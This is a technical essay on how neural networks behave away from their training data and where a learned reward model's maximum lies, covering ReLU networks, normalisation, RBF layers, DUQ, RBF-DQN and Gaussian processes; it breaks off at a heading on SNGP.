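# Neural networks that revert to a default away from their training data, and where learned rewards peak

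## How ordinary networks extrapolate and where a learned reward peaks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. A well-trained network usually predicts well near those examples. Far from them, the examples no longer constrain its output, which depends on the network's architecture (how its layers work and connect) and on incidental effects of training. Some architectures are designed so that, as an input moves away from the training data, the output returns to a fixed default value or the network's uncertainty estimate rises. Most networks in everyday use have no such feature. This difference matters most when someone searches for the input with the highest output.

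People routinely optimise against reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements or measurements to score outcomes. For a chatbot, people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to score answers as those people did, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. A protein designer might similarly fit a network to a few thousand laboratory measurements, then search for the sequence with the best predicted value. A network is useful here because it can score a million candidates in the time a person needs for a handful. But the search then optimises the predicted score rather than the actual quality of the outcome. In language models this can lead to reward overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

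Most possible inputs don't resemble anything recognisable. A 200-by-200 grid filled with random colours almost always looks like static, and photographs occupy an extremely thin region of the space of such grids. Machine-learning researchers call this region the data manifold, and they call an input unlike the training examples out-of-distribution, or OOD. If the input that a reward model scores highest lies near the manifold, it is recognisable and the training examples gave some basis for its score, but if it lies far away, the score rests on extrapolation alone.

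### Straight lines beyond the last bend

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a number t into max(0, t), so negative values become zero and positive values pass unchanged. The layers between rows of these units multiply by a matrix of weights and add a vector of constants, called biases. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) describe the resulting geometry in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. For a given input, each unit is either on, passing its value through, or off, giving zero. While the pattern of on and off units stays fixed, every layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector, so the whole network reduces to f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a depend only on the pattern. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat sides. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise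 linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling also have this property.

Because each region is convex, a straight ray outward from the origin cannot leave a region and return to it later. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one, and from there the output changes at a constant rate. For a reward model with a single output, if this rate is positive along even one ray, the reward has no maximum.

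A ReLU network can peak in the middle of its training data. For example, two ReLUs can form −|x|, which peaks at zero and falls on both sides. But such a peak requires that the output not end in an upward slope along any ray leading away from the data, and there are no training examples that far out to ensure this.

Hein and colleagues used the ray argument to prove a theorem about classifiers, which have one output f_k for each class k. The softmax function turns these outputs into confidences that sum to one, by dividing e^(f_k) by the sum of the same expression over all classes. Suppose no two classes have identical rows in V in any region. Then for almost every input x, the confidence in some class at αx tends to 1 as α grows. This happens because the class outputs change at different constant rates beyond the last crease, so the gap between the largest output and the rest widens in proportion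 to α, and softmax exponentiates that gap. The exceptions are the rare directions in which the leading rates tie. Dividing all outputs by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only moves the point at which the confidence becomes extreme.

The theorem needs an unbounded input space, but Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values have limits. Inside a bounded box, a piecewise-linear reward always reaches its maximum at a corner of one of its linear pieces, either where creases meet or on the wall of the box. Such peaks are not easy to train away. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and trained networks to give every class equal confidence on them, but the networks still had high-confidence inputs close to the noise images. They got better results by searching around each noise image for the input with the highest confidence and training on that.

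### Two examples and a line

Suppose a reward model has one input, x, and two training examples, with label 0 at x = 0 and label 1 at x = 1. A straight-line fit gives f(x) = x, which matches both examples exactly but predicts 10 at x = 10, ten times the highest training label. Because the two labels give the line a positive slope, the predicted reward is highest at the upper limit of whatever interval is searched. The maximum is at x = 10 for the interval from −5 to 10, and it moves to x = 100 if the interval is extended to 100.

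If we add an input z that has nothing to do with the reward, and z = 0 in both examples, the fit becomes f(x, z) = x + cz, which matches the examples for any c. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Because z is zero, c has no effect on the error and keeps its random starting value, say 0.01. An optimiser will still push z to its limit, because raising z raises f. If z can go up to 1,000, it contributes 10, as much as x does at x = 10. Realistic inputs have many coordinates like z. With 1,000 of them, each with a slope of size 0.01 and free to move by one unit, the optimiser again gains 10 without moving any coordinate far.

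In practice, ReLU networks become nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range, at least in low dimensions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions along rays outside that range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variance. They also proved that, for two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, the slope along a ray approaches its final value with an error that shrinks like 1/t at distance t. This regime is an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and training is equivalent to a form of regression with an exact solution.

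Linear extrapolation is correct if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input dimension constant during training, the networks extrapolated even linear functions badly. The input z is also constant during training.

### Why the top score probably lies off the manifold

A line is a crude model of a deep network, but a more general argument leads to the same conclusion. Even if the labels are perfect and the reward model errs only on unfamiliar inputs, those inputs vastly outnumber the familiar ones. A function chosen at random from all those that fit a set of labelled dog photographs would very likely give some bizarre image a higher dog score than any photograph of a dog. A trained network is less arbitrary than that, because its architecture, its training method and any penalty on complicated functions limit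 what it is likely to learn, which is why networks generalise at all. But a single input with too high a score can become the maximum, so preventing this would require the network to generalise across the entire input space, not merely on average.

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, have in effect run the test by adjusting an image's pixels to raise a classifier's score for some class. For a dog class in an early image classifier, the resulting image looked more like a Dalmatian than white noise does, but it was not a picture of a dog.

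That residual resemblance leaves some room for optimism. A much better network might have a top-scoring input close enough to a real dog to be acceptable, and how close is close enough depends on what the score is for. Developers can also collect fresh human labels on whatever the optimiser finds, and retrain. This works well when the optimiser discovers its exploits by trying them out. It works badly against a system that plans, because such a system could find a high-scoring course of action by reasoning from its model of the world, and carry it out before anyone had labelled anything similar. (A penalty on everything unfamiliar would catch such plans, along with the good novelties.)

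### The most facelike image

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) uses human faces to answer the claim that human values are fragile, meaning that a future shaped by all of them except one, such as boredom, might be worthless. Faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but image generators trained on photographs don't leave out noses. Almost none of the portraits on a well-known website of generated faces are anatomically odd, though Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. People leave out whole components when they write a list from memory, whereas learning from many examples tends to produce smaller errors. An AI system that learned someone's values as well as these generators learn faces might serve those values rather well.

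Critics of the analogy objected that a generator draws typical faces, whereas a system that pursues a learned score looks for the state with the highest score. The fair test, they said, would be to find the image that a face detector rates as most facelike and check whether it looks human. They expected it to look nightmarish. Similarly, they argued that the most probable essay under a language model may be a single word, which is no use to someone who wants a superb essay.

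Grace's defenders pointed out that the most probable point in the space from which a face generator draws gives an ordinary face. They also argued that hardly anyone who wants a good picture maximises a detector's score alone. Diffusion models, which turn noise into images step by step, combine a learned model of what images look like with a score for how well the image fits a request, and extra computation gives them better pictures rather than monstrous ones. A planner built on the same principle would look for good futures among realistic ones. Grace had claimed only that learned models don't leave out important features. This is a much weaker claim than that a detector can withstand every adversary, and it is not obvious that safety requires a detector that can.

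The critics answered that a model of realistic images protects the result by accepting a lower score in exchange for a more typical image. This sacrifices little for faces, but it may sacrifice a lot for plans if the best plans are unlike anything in the data. One of the defenders had noticed a similar tradeoff in diffusion planners, where giving the score more weight raises the predicted value of the planned trajectories but makes them less realistic.

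Distinguishing the two functions resolves much of the disagreement. A generator approximates a probability distribution, most of which lies on the data manifold if training has gone well. A reward model assigns a score, and ordinary training does not tie the maximum of that score to the manifold. The critics have the better case about where the score peaks. The defenders' point is about the search, which need never reach that peak if something else confines it to realistic inputs.

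### Reversion to a constant

For most strange inputs, a network's scores move toward a constant as the inputs get stranger, rather than climbing. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compared networks' predictions with the "optimal constant solution", the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a network trained on squared error, this is the mean of the labels, so in the example with x it is 0.5. The paper used eight datasets of images and text, and measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by how easily a simple classifier could tell it apart from the training set. The more unfamiliar the inputs, the closer the predictions came to the constant. A reward model that did this everywhere would give x = 10 a score near 0.5, below the 1 at x = 1, and its peak would be near the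 training data.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the size of the features, the intermediate vectors that pass from layer to layer. Features of training inputs line up with the directions that the next weight matrix amplifies most. Features of OOD inputs line up less well, so they shrink from layer to layer until the input has little effect on the output. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which in trained networks add up to roughly the optimal constant. They saw similar trends in networks with and without normalisation layers.

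They also used this effect in an experiment close to reward modelling. They trained a network with no special architecture on small photographs from ten classes, to predict the reward for naming each class or for abstaining. The reward was +1 for a correct name, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Any given class is right one time in ten, so the constant for naming it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, and the constant for abstaining is 0. As the researchers added noise to the photographs, the predicted rewards drifted towards these constants and the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, trained on the same photographs to name the class, had no such cautious default and almost never abstained.

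But nobody had selected those noisy photographs for their scores. Kang and colleagues also tried inputs that somebody had. They took handwritten digits and altered each pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, a standard form of adversarial attack. The altered digits were more unfamiliar than the originals, yet the predictions for them lay further from the constant, and their features were larger at every layer. A likely explanation is that the attack steers inputs towards the very directions that the weights amplify. Optimisation against a reward model is a search of the same type, so I would not expect reversion on average to say much about the maximum — 

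the one input that such a search exists to find.

Reversion can fail without an adversary, too. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. When they blurred the faces, its estimates reverted towards the constant, but when they added speckled noise, the estimates rose away from it. They guess that the network treated uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If the output had been a reward, adding speckle would have been an easy way to raise it.

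Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate in straight lines, while Kang and colleagues found that predictions move towards a constant. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) suggests how both can hold. When inputs have very many dimensions, the kernel that describes an infinitely wide ReLU network is nearly constant until the inputs become large. Much of the unfamiliar input space lies within this nearly constant range, and linear growth takes over only beyond it.

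### Normalisation puts a ceiling on the score

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain normalisation layers that rule out unlimited growth. Layer normalisation takes a feature vector of d numbers, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A simpler variant, RMSNorm, only divides by the root mean square. Both discard the vector's length, and *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes them as projections onto a sphere of radius √d. The network then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ_i. After RMSNorm, the result z therefore lies on the ellipsoid Σ z_i²/γ_i² = d, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the gains alone determine its shape. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that a language model's raw outputs also lie on an ellipsoid, because only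 a linear map follows the last normalisation.

To turn such a model into a reward model, engineers can replace the final map with a single row of weights w and a bias b. If u is the vector of normalised features, a point on the sphere, then the reward is Σ w_i γ_i u_i + b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it cannot exceed √d · ‖w⊙γ‖ + b, where w⊙γ is the vector with entries w_i γ_i. The reward reaches this maximum only if u points along w⊙γ. Realistic texts produce features in some part of the sphere, which may not include that direction. An optimiser may therefore still increase the reward by leaving the manifold, but only up to this maximum.

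Ziomek and colleagues proved a stronger result for trained networks, again assuming infinite width. After training on some finite datasets, a fully connected ReLU network without normalisation has an expected output that grows without bound. Adding a single layer norm anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every dataset, however distant the input. In experiments on one-dimensional curves, small networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while normalised ones soon levelled off. The researchers then trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and tested them on larger proteins. The normalised networks explained 50% of the variance and the plain network 31%, though they performed almost equally well on proteins in the training size range.

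This bound is of limited help in locating a peak. It grows with the number of training examples and can lie far above the highest label. It also depends on assumptions about training. Ziomek and colleagues show that without them, weights that fit the data perfectly can still give arbitrarily large outputs. Even when the output is bounded, it can level off without coming back down. If a normalised network's output in the example with x rose to 1.5 and stayed there, x = 10 would still score higher than x = 1, the best labelled input.

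## Radial-basis-function output layers

An output comes back down away from the data if the network assembles it from functions that fade with distance. Broomhead and Lowe (1988), in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, proposed a network built from radial basis functions, or RBFs. Each RBF depends only on the distance between the input and a fixed point, its centre. The output is a weighted sum,

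s(x) = λ_0 + Σ_j λ_j φ(‖x − y_j‖),

where y_j is a centre, φ is the chosen function of distance, λ_j is a weight and λ_0 is a constant offset. With the Gaussian φ(r) = exp(−r²), each term is a bump of height λ_j that has all but vanished three units from its centre.

The idea for RBF networks came from surface fitting. Lowe (2015), in *Radial Basis Function Networks*, recalls Broomhead's excitement about a talk by the Cambridge mathematician Mike Powell on interpolating functions over lattices. The neural networks of the time trained slowly and could get stuck in poor solutions. An RBF network's output is linear in its weights if the centres are fixed, so ordinary least squares finds the best weights directly. Powell's method placed a centre on every data point and forced the surface through all of them. Broomhead and Lowe allowed fewer centres, placed anywhere, because a surface that passes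 through every noisy measurement also fits the noise.

### A sum that fades to its offset

The two earlier examples have label 0 at x = 0 and label 1 at x = 1. With a Gaussian centered on each and no offset, the weights that fit them are about −0.43 and 1.16. The resulting curve peaks at 1.02 near x = 1.1. At x = 10, where the straight line predicted 10, the curve is effectively zero.

An optimiser also keeps the irrelevant input z at 0. Distance depends on every coordinate, so moving z away from 0 multiplies both bumps by exp(−z²), which shrinks any positive score. The drawback is that this factor would lower the score even if the change in z were a real improvement.

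Hein and colleagues proved a version of this for classifiers, as a contrast to their theorem about ReLU networks. Suppose each of K class outputs is a weighted sum of the functions exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), centred on the training points x_l. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let α be the largest such total. Then every class has a confidence within ε of 1/K as soon as the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

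r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1 and α = 100, all confidences lie between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.6. Weights ten times as large would increase that distance only to about 3.0.

Whether an RBF network's output reverts to a default far from its training data depends on φ. Broomhead and Lowe used both the Gaussian and the multiquadric, φ(r) = √(1 + r²), which grows with distance. They fitted each to the exclusive-or problem, in which the label is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Both surfaces match the four labels exactly. The Gaussian surface has its two maxima close to the corners with label 1, while the multiquadric surface has no such maxima and diverges rapidly outside the unit square. Lowe calls it a mistake to assume that RBFs must be local or Gaussian, and warns that Gaussians can behave badly numerically.

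The offset can also move the peak away from the data. In another version of the exclusive-or problem, Broomhead and Lowe used only two Gaussians, centred on the corners with label 0, and fitted the offset λ_0 along with the weights. The fit is again exact, with both weights at −2.50 and an offset of 2.84. The negative weights lower the output near the two centres. Away from the data the output rises towards 2.84, nearly three times the highest label, and the contours in the paper go up to 2.44. The network does revert to a default, but that default is also its highest score. A designer who wants the peak near the data should therefore set the offset by hand, or leave it out, rather than fit it.

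### Averaging instead of adding

Many RBF layers divide by the sum of the basis functions:

f(x) = Σ_i w_i v_i / Σ_i w_i, with w_i = φ(‖x − y_i‖).

The output is now a weighted average of the values v_i attached to the centres, so it can never exceed the highest of them, but it no longer fades with distance from the centres. Suppose φ(r) = exp(−βr), where β controls how fast the weights fall, and the input lies at distance t from the origin in the direction of a unit vector u. As t grows, the distance to centre y_i approaches t − u·y_i. Every weight then contains the same factor exp(−βt), which cancels in the division. The output therefore tends to an average with weights proportional to exp(β u·y_i), which favours the centres furthest in the direction u. With Gaussians, the output tends to the value of a single centre in almost every direction.

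In the example with x, a normalised layer of this exponential form gives exactly 1 for every x from 1 upwards, so x = 10 and x = 1,000 both tie with the best labelled input. The layer behaves better along z, where the two centres become equally distant as z grows and the score falls to the average of their values, 0.5. Leaving the data does not raise the score here, but along x it does not lower it either, so a slight upward error anywhere on the plateau would become the maximum.

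Researchers working on prediction saw normalisation's loss of locality as an advantage. Bugmann (1998), in *Normalized Gaussian Radial Basis Function networks*, describes how the centres of a normalised network divide the input space into regions, and attributes the network's excellent generalisation to this. Heimes and van Heuveln (2002), in *The normalized radial basis function neural network*, likewise present normalisation as a way to improve extrapolation. The value of the nearest centre is a sensible prediction for an input slightly outside the data. Under optimisation, I would rather the network gave a low value there, since an optimiser will seek out inputs whose values are overestimated.

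### Deterministic uncertainty quantification

LeNet-5, a 1998 convolutional network for reading handwritten characters, had one RBF output unit per class. Each unit computed the squared distance between 84 features and a target vector, and the network chose the class with the smallest distance. The designers set the targets by hand, as stylised 7-by-12 bitmaps of the characters. If the targets had been learned, training could have made every distance zero by giving all classes the same target and mapping every input onto it. The designers also hoped that large distances would help reject inputs that were not characters.

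Softmax outputs soon replaced radial-basis-function (RBF) output layers. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) attribute this to unstable centres and to saturating gradients, which leave almost no training signal when features are far from a centre. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), is an RBF classifier that fixes both problems.

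DUQ starts with a feature extractor f_θ, which is a deep network without its output layer. Each class c has a weight matrix W_c and a centroid e_c, a vector of n numbers. The score for the class is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f_θ(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where σ is the length scale. The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards zero with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score as its certainty. Softmax confidences must sum to one, but these scores can all be low at once, as they should be for an input that belongs to no class.

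The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, an approach known as one-versus-rest:

L = −Σ_c [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)],

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The logarithm is what restores the training signal. For the correct class, −log K_c is just the squared distance to the centroid times a constant, so the pull towards the centroid gets stronger as the features get further away.

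DUQ sets each class's centroid to a slowly moving average of the transformed features W_c f_θ(x) of that class's training examples, rather than learning it by gradient descent. It keeps a running count of the examples and a running sum of their transformed features, and divides the sum by the count to get the centroid. With each batch, it replaces both totals with a weighted average of the old total and the batch's total, giving the old one 99% to 99.9% of the weight. Training also needs a penalty on large weights, because otherwise the centroids keep drifting outwards.

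This bears on the argument about the most facelike image, because DUQ gives the highest possible dog score to an input whose features equal the average features of the training dogs. Softmax confidence instead keeps rising toward 1 as the gap between class outputs widens. DUQ therefore ties the peak to the training data, but only in feature space. Many inputs can share the same features, so a bizarre image also gets the highest possible score if the extractor maps it onto the features of an average dog, a failure called feature collapse.

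To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the loss:

λ (‖∇_x Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)².

The gradient measures how quickly the total score changes as the input changes, and λ here sets how strongly the penalty pushes the gradient's squared length towards 1. A one-sided penalty would apply only above 1, so a function that ignored its input entirely would satisfy it. The two-sided version also penalises functions that change too little with the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this explanation speculative, because a gradient points in one direction and the function can still ignore changes at right angles to it.

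Sensitivity is not always desirable, either. In one of the paper's examples, the label depends only on the sign of x_1, and an input has x_2 = 1,000, far outside the training range. The model should flag this value if x_2 is a medical measurement, but ignore it if x_2 is the temperature on a distant planet. The labels do not determine which response is right, just as they did not determine the slope along z.

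### What DUQ detects

The clearest demonstration uses two moons, a dataset of points that form two interlocking crescents in a plane. DUQ was certain on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else, including the gap between them. A deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts, was uncertain only along the boundary between the two classes, because its members had all learned nearly the same diagonal line. Without the gradient penalty, DUQ was also certain in places very far from the data, and a one-sided penalty didn't help.

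The researchers then trained DUQ on one set of images and tested whether its certainty could separate new images of the same type from those in a different dataset. In one test, they trained on clothing (FashionMNIST) and used handwritten digits (MNIST) as the unfamiliar images. In the other, they trained on photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and used house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar images. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher certainty than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

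| Method | FashionMNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DUQ with two-sided penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| DUQ without penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| Single softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| Likelihood ratio from generative models | 0.994 | 0.930 |

When DUQ is trained on FashionMNIST and tested on telling it apart from MNIST, almost all of its gain over softmax comes from the RBF output and very little from the gradient penalty. Stronger penalties lowered the AUROC to about 0.93. The penalty is essential on the harder pair, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where DUQ without it did worse than an ordinary softmax network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect this is because the photographs within each class vary so much that training forces their representations together to reach the class centroid. The penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10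 from 94.2% to 93.2% and made each pass through the training data take almost four times as long.

These figures are averages over images that nobody had optimised. Most CIFAR-10 test images scored close to 1, while the house numbers were spread fairly evenly across the whole range. The two sets are well separated on average, but some house numbers score as high as typical CIFAR-10 images, so a search for the highest score could settle on one of them.

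### A scalar reward has no classes

DUQ's loss doesn't carry over to regression, the prediction of a number, because DUQ needs class labels for training. The loss uses the label y_c to determine which distance to shrink, and the centroid update averages the features of examples that share a label. Neither a numerical reward, such as 0.73, nor a human judgement that one answer is better than another provides a class label.

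One could divide the reward scale into bands and treat each band as a class, but the loss would then pull every kind of excellent outcome towards the top band's single centroid. This risks the same squashing that seems to have hurt DUQ on CIFAR-10. The loss would also ignore the order of the bands, so mistaking 0.7 for 0.1 would be penalised no more than mistaking it for 0.8.

A network with a distance-based output layer can still train on squared error like any other regression model if each centre has a learned value, as in the normalised layer above.

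### Learned centres for scoring actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many methods estimate a value function Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The agent then needs to find the action with the highest estimate, which is easy with four buttons to choose from but hard when an action is a list of motor torques, because an ordinary network's estimate can have many local peaks.

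Asadi, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Radial-Basis Value Functions for Continuous Control*, made this search easy by changing the output layer. A deep network reads the state and produces N centroids a_i(s), which are points in the space of actions, and a value v_i(s) for each. The estimate for any action is the normalised average

Q̂(s, a) = Σ_i exp(−β‖a − a_i(s)‖) v_i(s) / Σ_i exp(−β‖a − a_i(s)‖).

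Only the action passes through the RBF layer. The state passes through ordinary layers, so nothing makes the estimate revert to a default in an unfamiliar state.

By their Theorem 1, the maximum of Q̂ over all actions equals its maximum over the centroids if actions are one-dimensional. In more dimensions the two maxima may differ, but by at most order e^(−β). The agent therefore chooses an action by evaluating Q̂ at each of the N centroids and picking the one with the highest value.

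The proof in one dimension starts with a step to the right between two neighbouring centroids. This step shrinks the weights of all centroids on the left by one common factor and raises the weights of all those on the right by another. Q̂ is therefore a mixture of two fixed numbers, one for each side, and it moves steadily from one towards the other, so it has no peak between the centroids. Beyond the outermost centroids Q̂ is constant, as on the plateau from x = 1 upwards.

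In more dimensions, call the centroid with the highest value a_1. Q̂ can't exceed v_1 anywhere, because it is an average. At a_1 itself it falls short of v_1 by at most

Δ Σ_{i≥2} 1 / (1 + exp(β‖a_1 − a_i‖)),

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest centroid values. This does shrink exponentially as β grows, but the rate depends on how far apart the centroids are. If the only other centroid is 0.1 away, β has to reach about 46 before the shortfall is guaranteed to be under 1% of Δ. The theorem covers only the normalised layer with this exponential function, and may fail for plain sums or other RBFs.

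Asadi and colleagues first tested the layer on ordinary regression. They sampled 500 points from a bumpy function on a square and fitted a layer with 20 centroids to them by minimizing squared error. The fit was accurate, and the best centroid lay close to the true maximum. The experiment did not test extrapolation, because the samples covered the whole square.

They then added the layer to deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm that normally handles only a finite list of actions, and called the result RBF-DQN. On six simulated control tasks, with results averaged over 20 runs each, RBF-DQN clearly beat two earlier methods that also learn only a value function. It matched or beat leading actor-critic methods, which train a separate network to choose actions, and it used two networks, while some of those methods need five or six. Five centroids gave reasonable performance, and more improved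 it. Intermediate values of β often worked best. Large values tighten the theorem's bound but make each centroid's influence so local that the network generalises poorly.

In *Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Robotic Manipulation in Multi-Task Sparse*, Rammohan, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested RBF-DQN on five simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer, with a reward only on completion. RBF-DQN needed about a third as many attempts as three leading alternatives, though they ran each method only three times. They mention that RBF-DQN tends to overestimate values and that they were working on a remedy.

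A bounded output with an easily found maximum can still overestimate. The theorem places the maximum at or near a centroid, but it does not require that centroid to be near any action the agent has tried. The network computes the centroids for each state instead of taking them from the data, and training moves them wherever that reduces the error.

The example with x shows how this can go wrong. Take β = 1 and add a third centroid at x = 10 with a value of 5. At the two training inputs, the new centroid's relative weight is about 0.0001 or less, so it changes the predictions there by less than 0.001. Training therefore barely corrects the value of 5, which persists for the same reason as the random slope along z. At x = 10, the predicted reward is just under 5. The maximum is at a centroid, as the theorem guarantees, but that centroid is nine units from the nearest training example.

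A plain RBF sum gives some protection against this. Broomhead and Lowe's least-squares method picks the smallest weights that fit equally well, so in this example a stray bump at x = 10 would have a height of almost zero. In RBF-DQN, a deep network produces the values, and no such rule applies to them.

Online reinforcement learning itself corrects overestimates, because an agent that overrates an action will soon try it, observe the disappointing reward and train on it. Asadi and colleagues add that if a region of actions is good, the agent visits it often and training moves more centroids there. All the control results above come from agents that could test their estimates in this way, so they provide little evidence about a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset and then optimised.

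With a fixed dataset, the direct remedy is to return to Powell's arrangement, with one centre on each training example. Every bump then sits on a labelled input, and the labels determine its height. Lowe points out that this makes the network grow with the data, and that the computation needed for the matrix inversion grows even faster.

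## Gaussian-process output layers

An RBF network with one centre on each training example makes predictions that fade to a default away from the data, but it gives no measure of how far to trust them. A Gaussian process, or GP, supplies both. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Before looking at any labels, the modeller picks a prior mean m_0, which serves as the default value, and a kernel k(x, x'), which is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The RBF kernel is

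k(x, x') = σ² exp(−‖x − x'‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where σ² is the prior variance and ℓ is the length scale. Under this kernel, inputs much closer together than ℓ have nearly equal values, and inputs many length scales apart have nearly independent ones. Labels therefore carry almost no information about a distant input, and the model's belief there stays where it started.

### The posterior, near and far

Suppose there are N training inputs x_i, and each label y_i is the function's value at x_i plus noise of variance τ. We subtract m_0 from the function values and labels so that their prior means are zero. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between pairs of training inputs, and k_* the vector of kernel values between a new input x and each training input.

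To predict the value g(x), look for weights w that make the remainder g(x) − wᵀy uncorrelated with the labels. The covariance between the remainder and the labels is k_* − (K + τI)w, which is zero when w = (K + τI)⁻¹k_*. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero correlation are independent, so learning the labels changes nothing about the remainder. Given the labels, g(x) must then have mean wᵀy and the variance of the remainder. Adding m_0 back gives the posterior mean and variance:

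μ(x) = m_0 + k_*ᵀ (K + τI)⁻¹ (y − m_0)

v(x) = σ² − k_*ᵀ (K + τI)⁻¹ k_*

The mean is a constant m_0 plus a weighted sum of RBFs, one centered on each training input. With m_0 = 0 and no noise, it is Powell's interpolating surface. The variance depends on the positions of the inputs but not on the labels.

If r is the distance from x to the nearest training input, every entry of k_* is at most σ² exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)). As r grows, the mean approaches m_0 at least as fast as this exponential shrinks, and the variance approaches σ² at least as fast as the square of the exponential shrinks. At r = 3ℓ, the exponential is about 0.011 and its square is about 0.0001.

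With kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²), a prior mean of 0 and no noise, a Gaussian process fitted to the same two examples at x = 0 and x = 1 has the RBF network's curve as its posterior mean. The standard deviation is zero at both examples, 0.34 halfway between them, 0.92 at x = 2 and practically 1 from x = 3 onwards. It also rises when the irrelevant input z moves away from 0. The prior mean has the same role as Broomhead and Lowe's offset, except that the modeller sets it before training.

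### Distance awareness and the uniform guess

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, set out to give deep networks this behaviour. The longer account by Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, defines the target as follows. A model is distance aware if some summary u(x) of its predictive distribution, such as the variance or the entropy, satisfies

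u(x) = v(d(x, X_IND)),

where v is a monotonic function, X_IND is the domain of the training data and d is the average distance from x to points in that domain. The distance should be one that matters for the task. For sentences, that means difference in meaning rather than the number of words changed.

Taken literally, the definition excludes Gaussian processes, the model that inspired it. If half the training inputs are at −10 and half at 10, every point from −10 to 10 has an average distance of 10 from them, so the definition requires the same uncertainty at 0, where there are no data, as at the training inputs. The 2020 version averages squared distances, which makes 0 closer to the training data than the training inputs themselves are. A GP with a length scale of 1 has almost no uncertainty at 10 and almost the maximum at 0, because its variance depends almost entirely on nearby examples.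 This behaviour is more useful, and it is what people usually mean by distance awareness.

The case for it rests on a worst-case argument about classifiers. Liu and colleagues assume that a model can learn the right class probabilities inside the training domain, while outside it the true labels could be anything. They judge predictions by a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a loss that only the true probabilities minimise on average. (Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, does not qualify. A model that ignores its input and always reports the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated.)

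Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, shows how the argument runs. Outside the domain, suppose that an adversary picks the correct class. The worst choice for the model is whichever class it thought least likely. Among K classes, the least likely has a probability of at most 1/K, and reaches 1/K only if all classes are equally likely. A uniform guess therefore limits the loss to log K, and any other guess risks more. With ten classes the limit is 2.3, whereas a model that puts 99% on one class and splits the rest evenly risks 6.8. Liu and colleagues prove the same for a wide family of scoring rules. Since the adversary can choose separately at each input, the best prediction overall is a mixture:

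p(y | x) = p_IND(y | x) · P(x in domain) + (1/K) · P(x outside domain).

To form this mixture, a model needs to estimate whether x is in the domain, so Liu and colleagues call distance awareness a necessary condition. They concede that the argument is conservative. It is reasonable for a classifier trained on trucks to favour "truck" when shown a pickup truck, because real data are not usually adversarial.

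The argument leads to a different conclusion for a numerical reward. If the true reward of an unfamiliar outcome could be anything between a and b, the prediction with the smallest worst-case squared error is the midpoint. But the midpoint can be too generous a default for optimisation, because someone who has to choose an outcome and wants a guarantee should count the unfamiliar one as worth only a.

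### The output layer of SNGP

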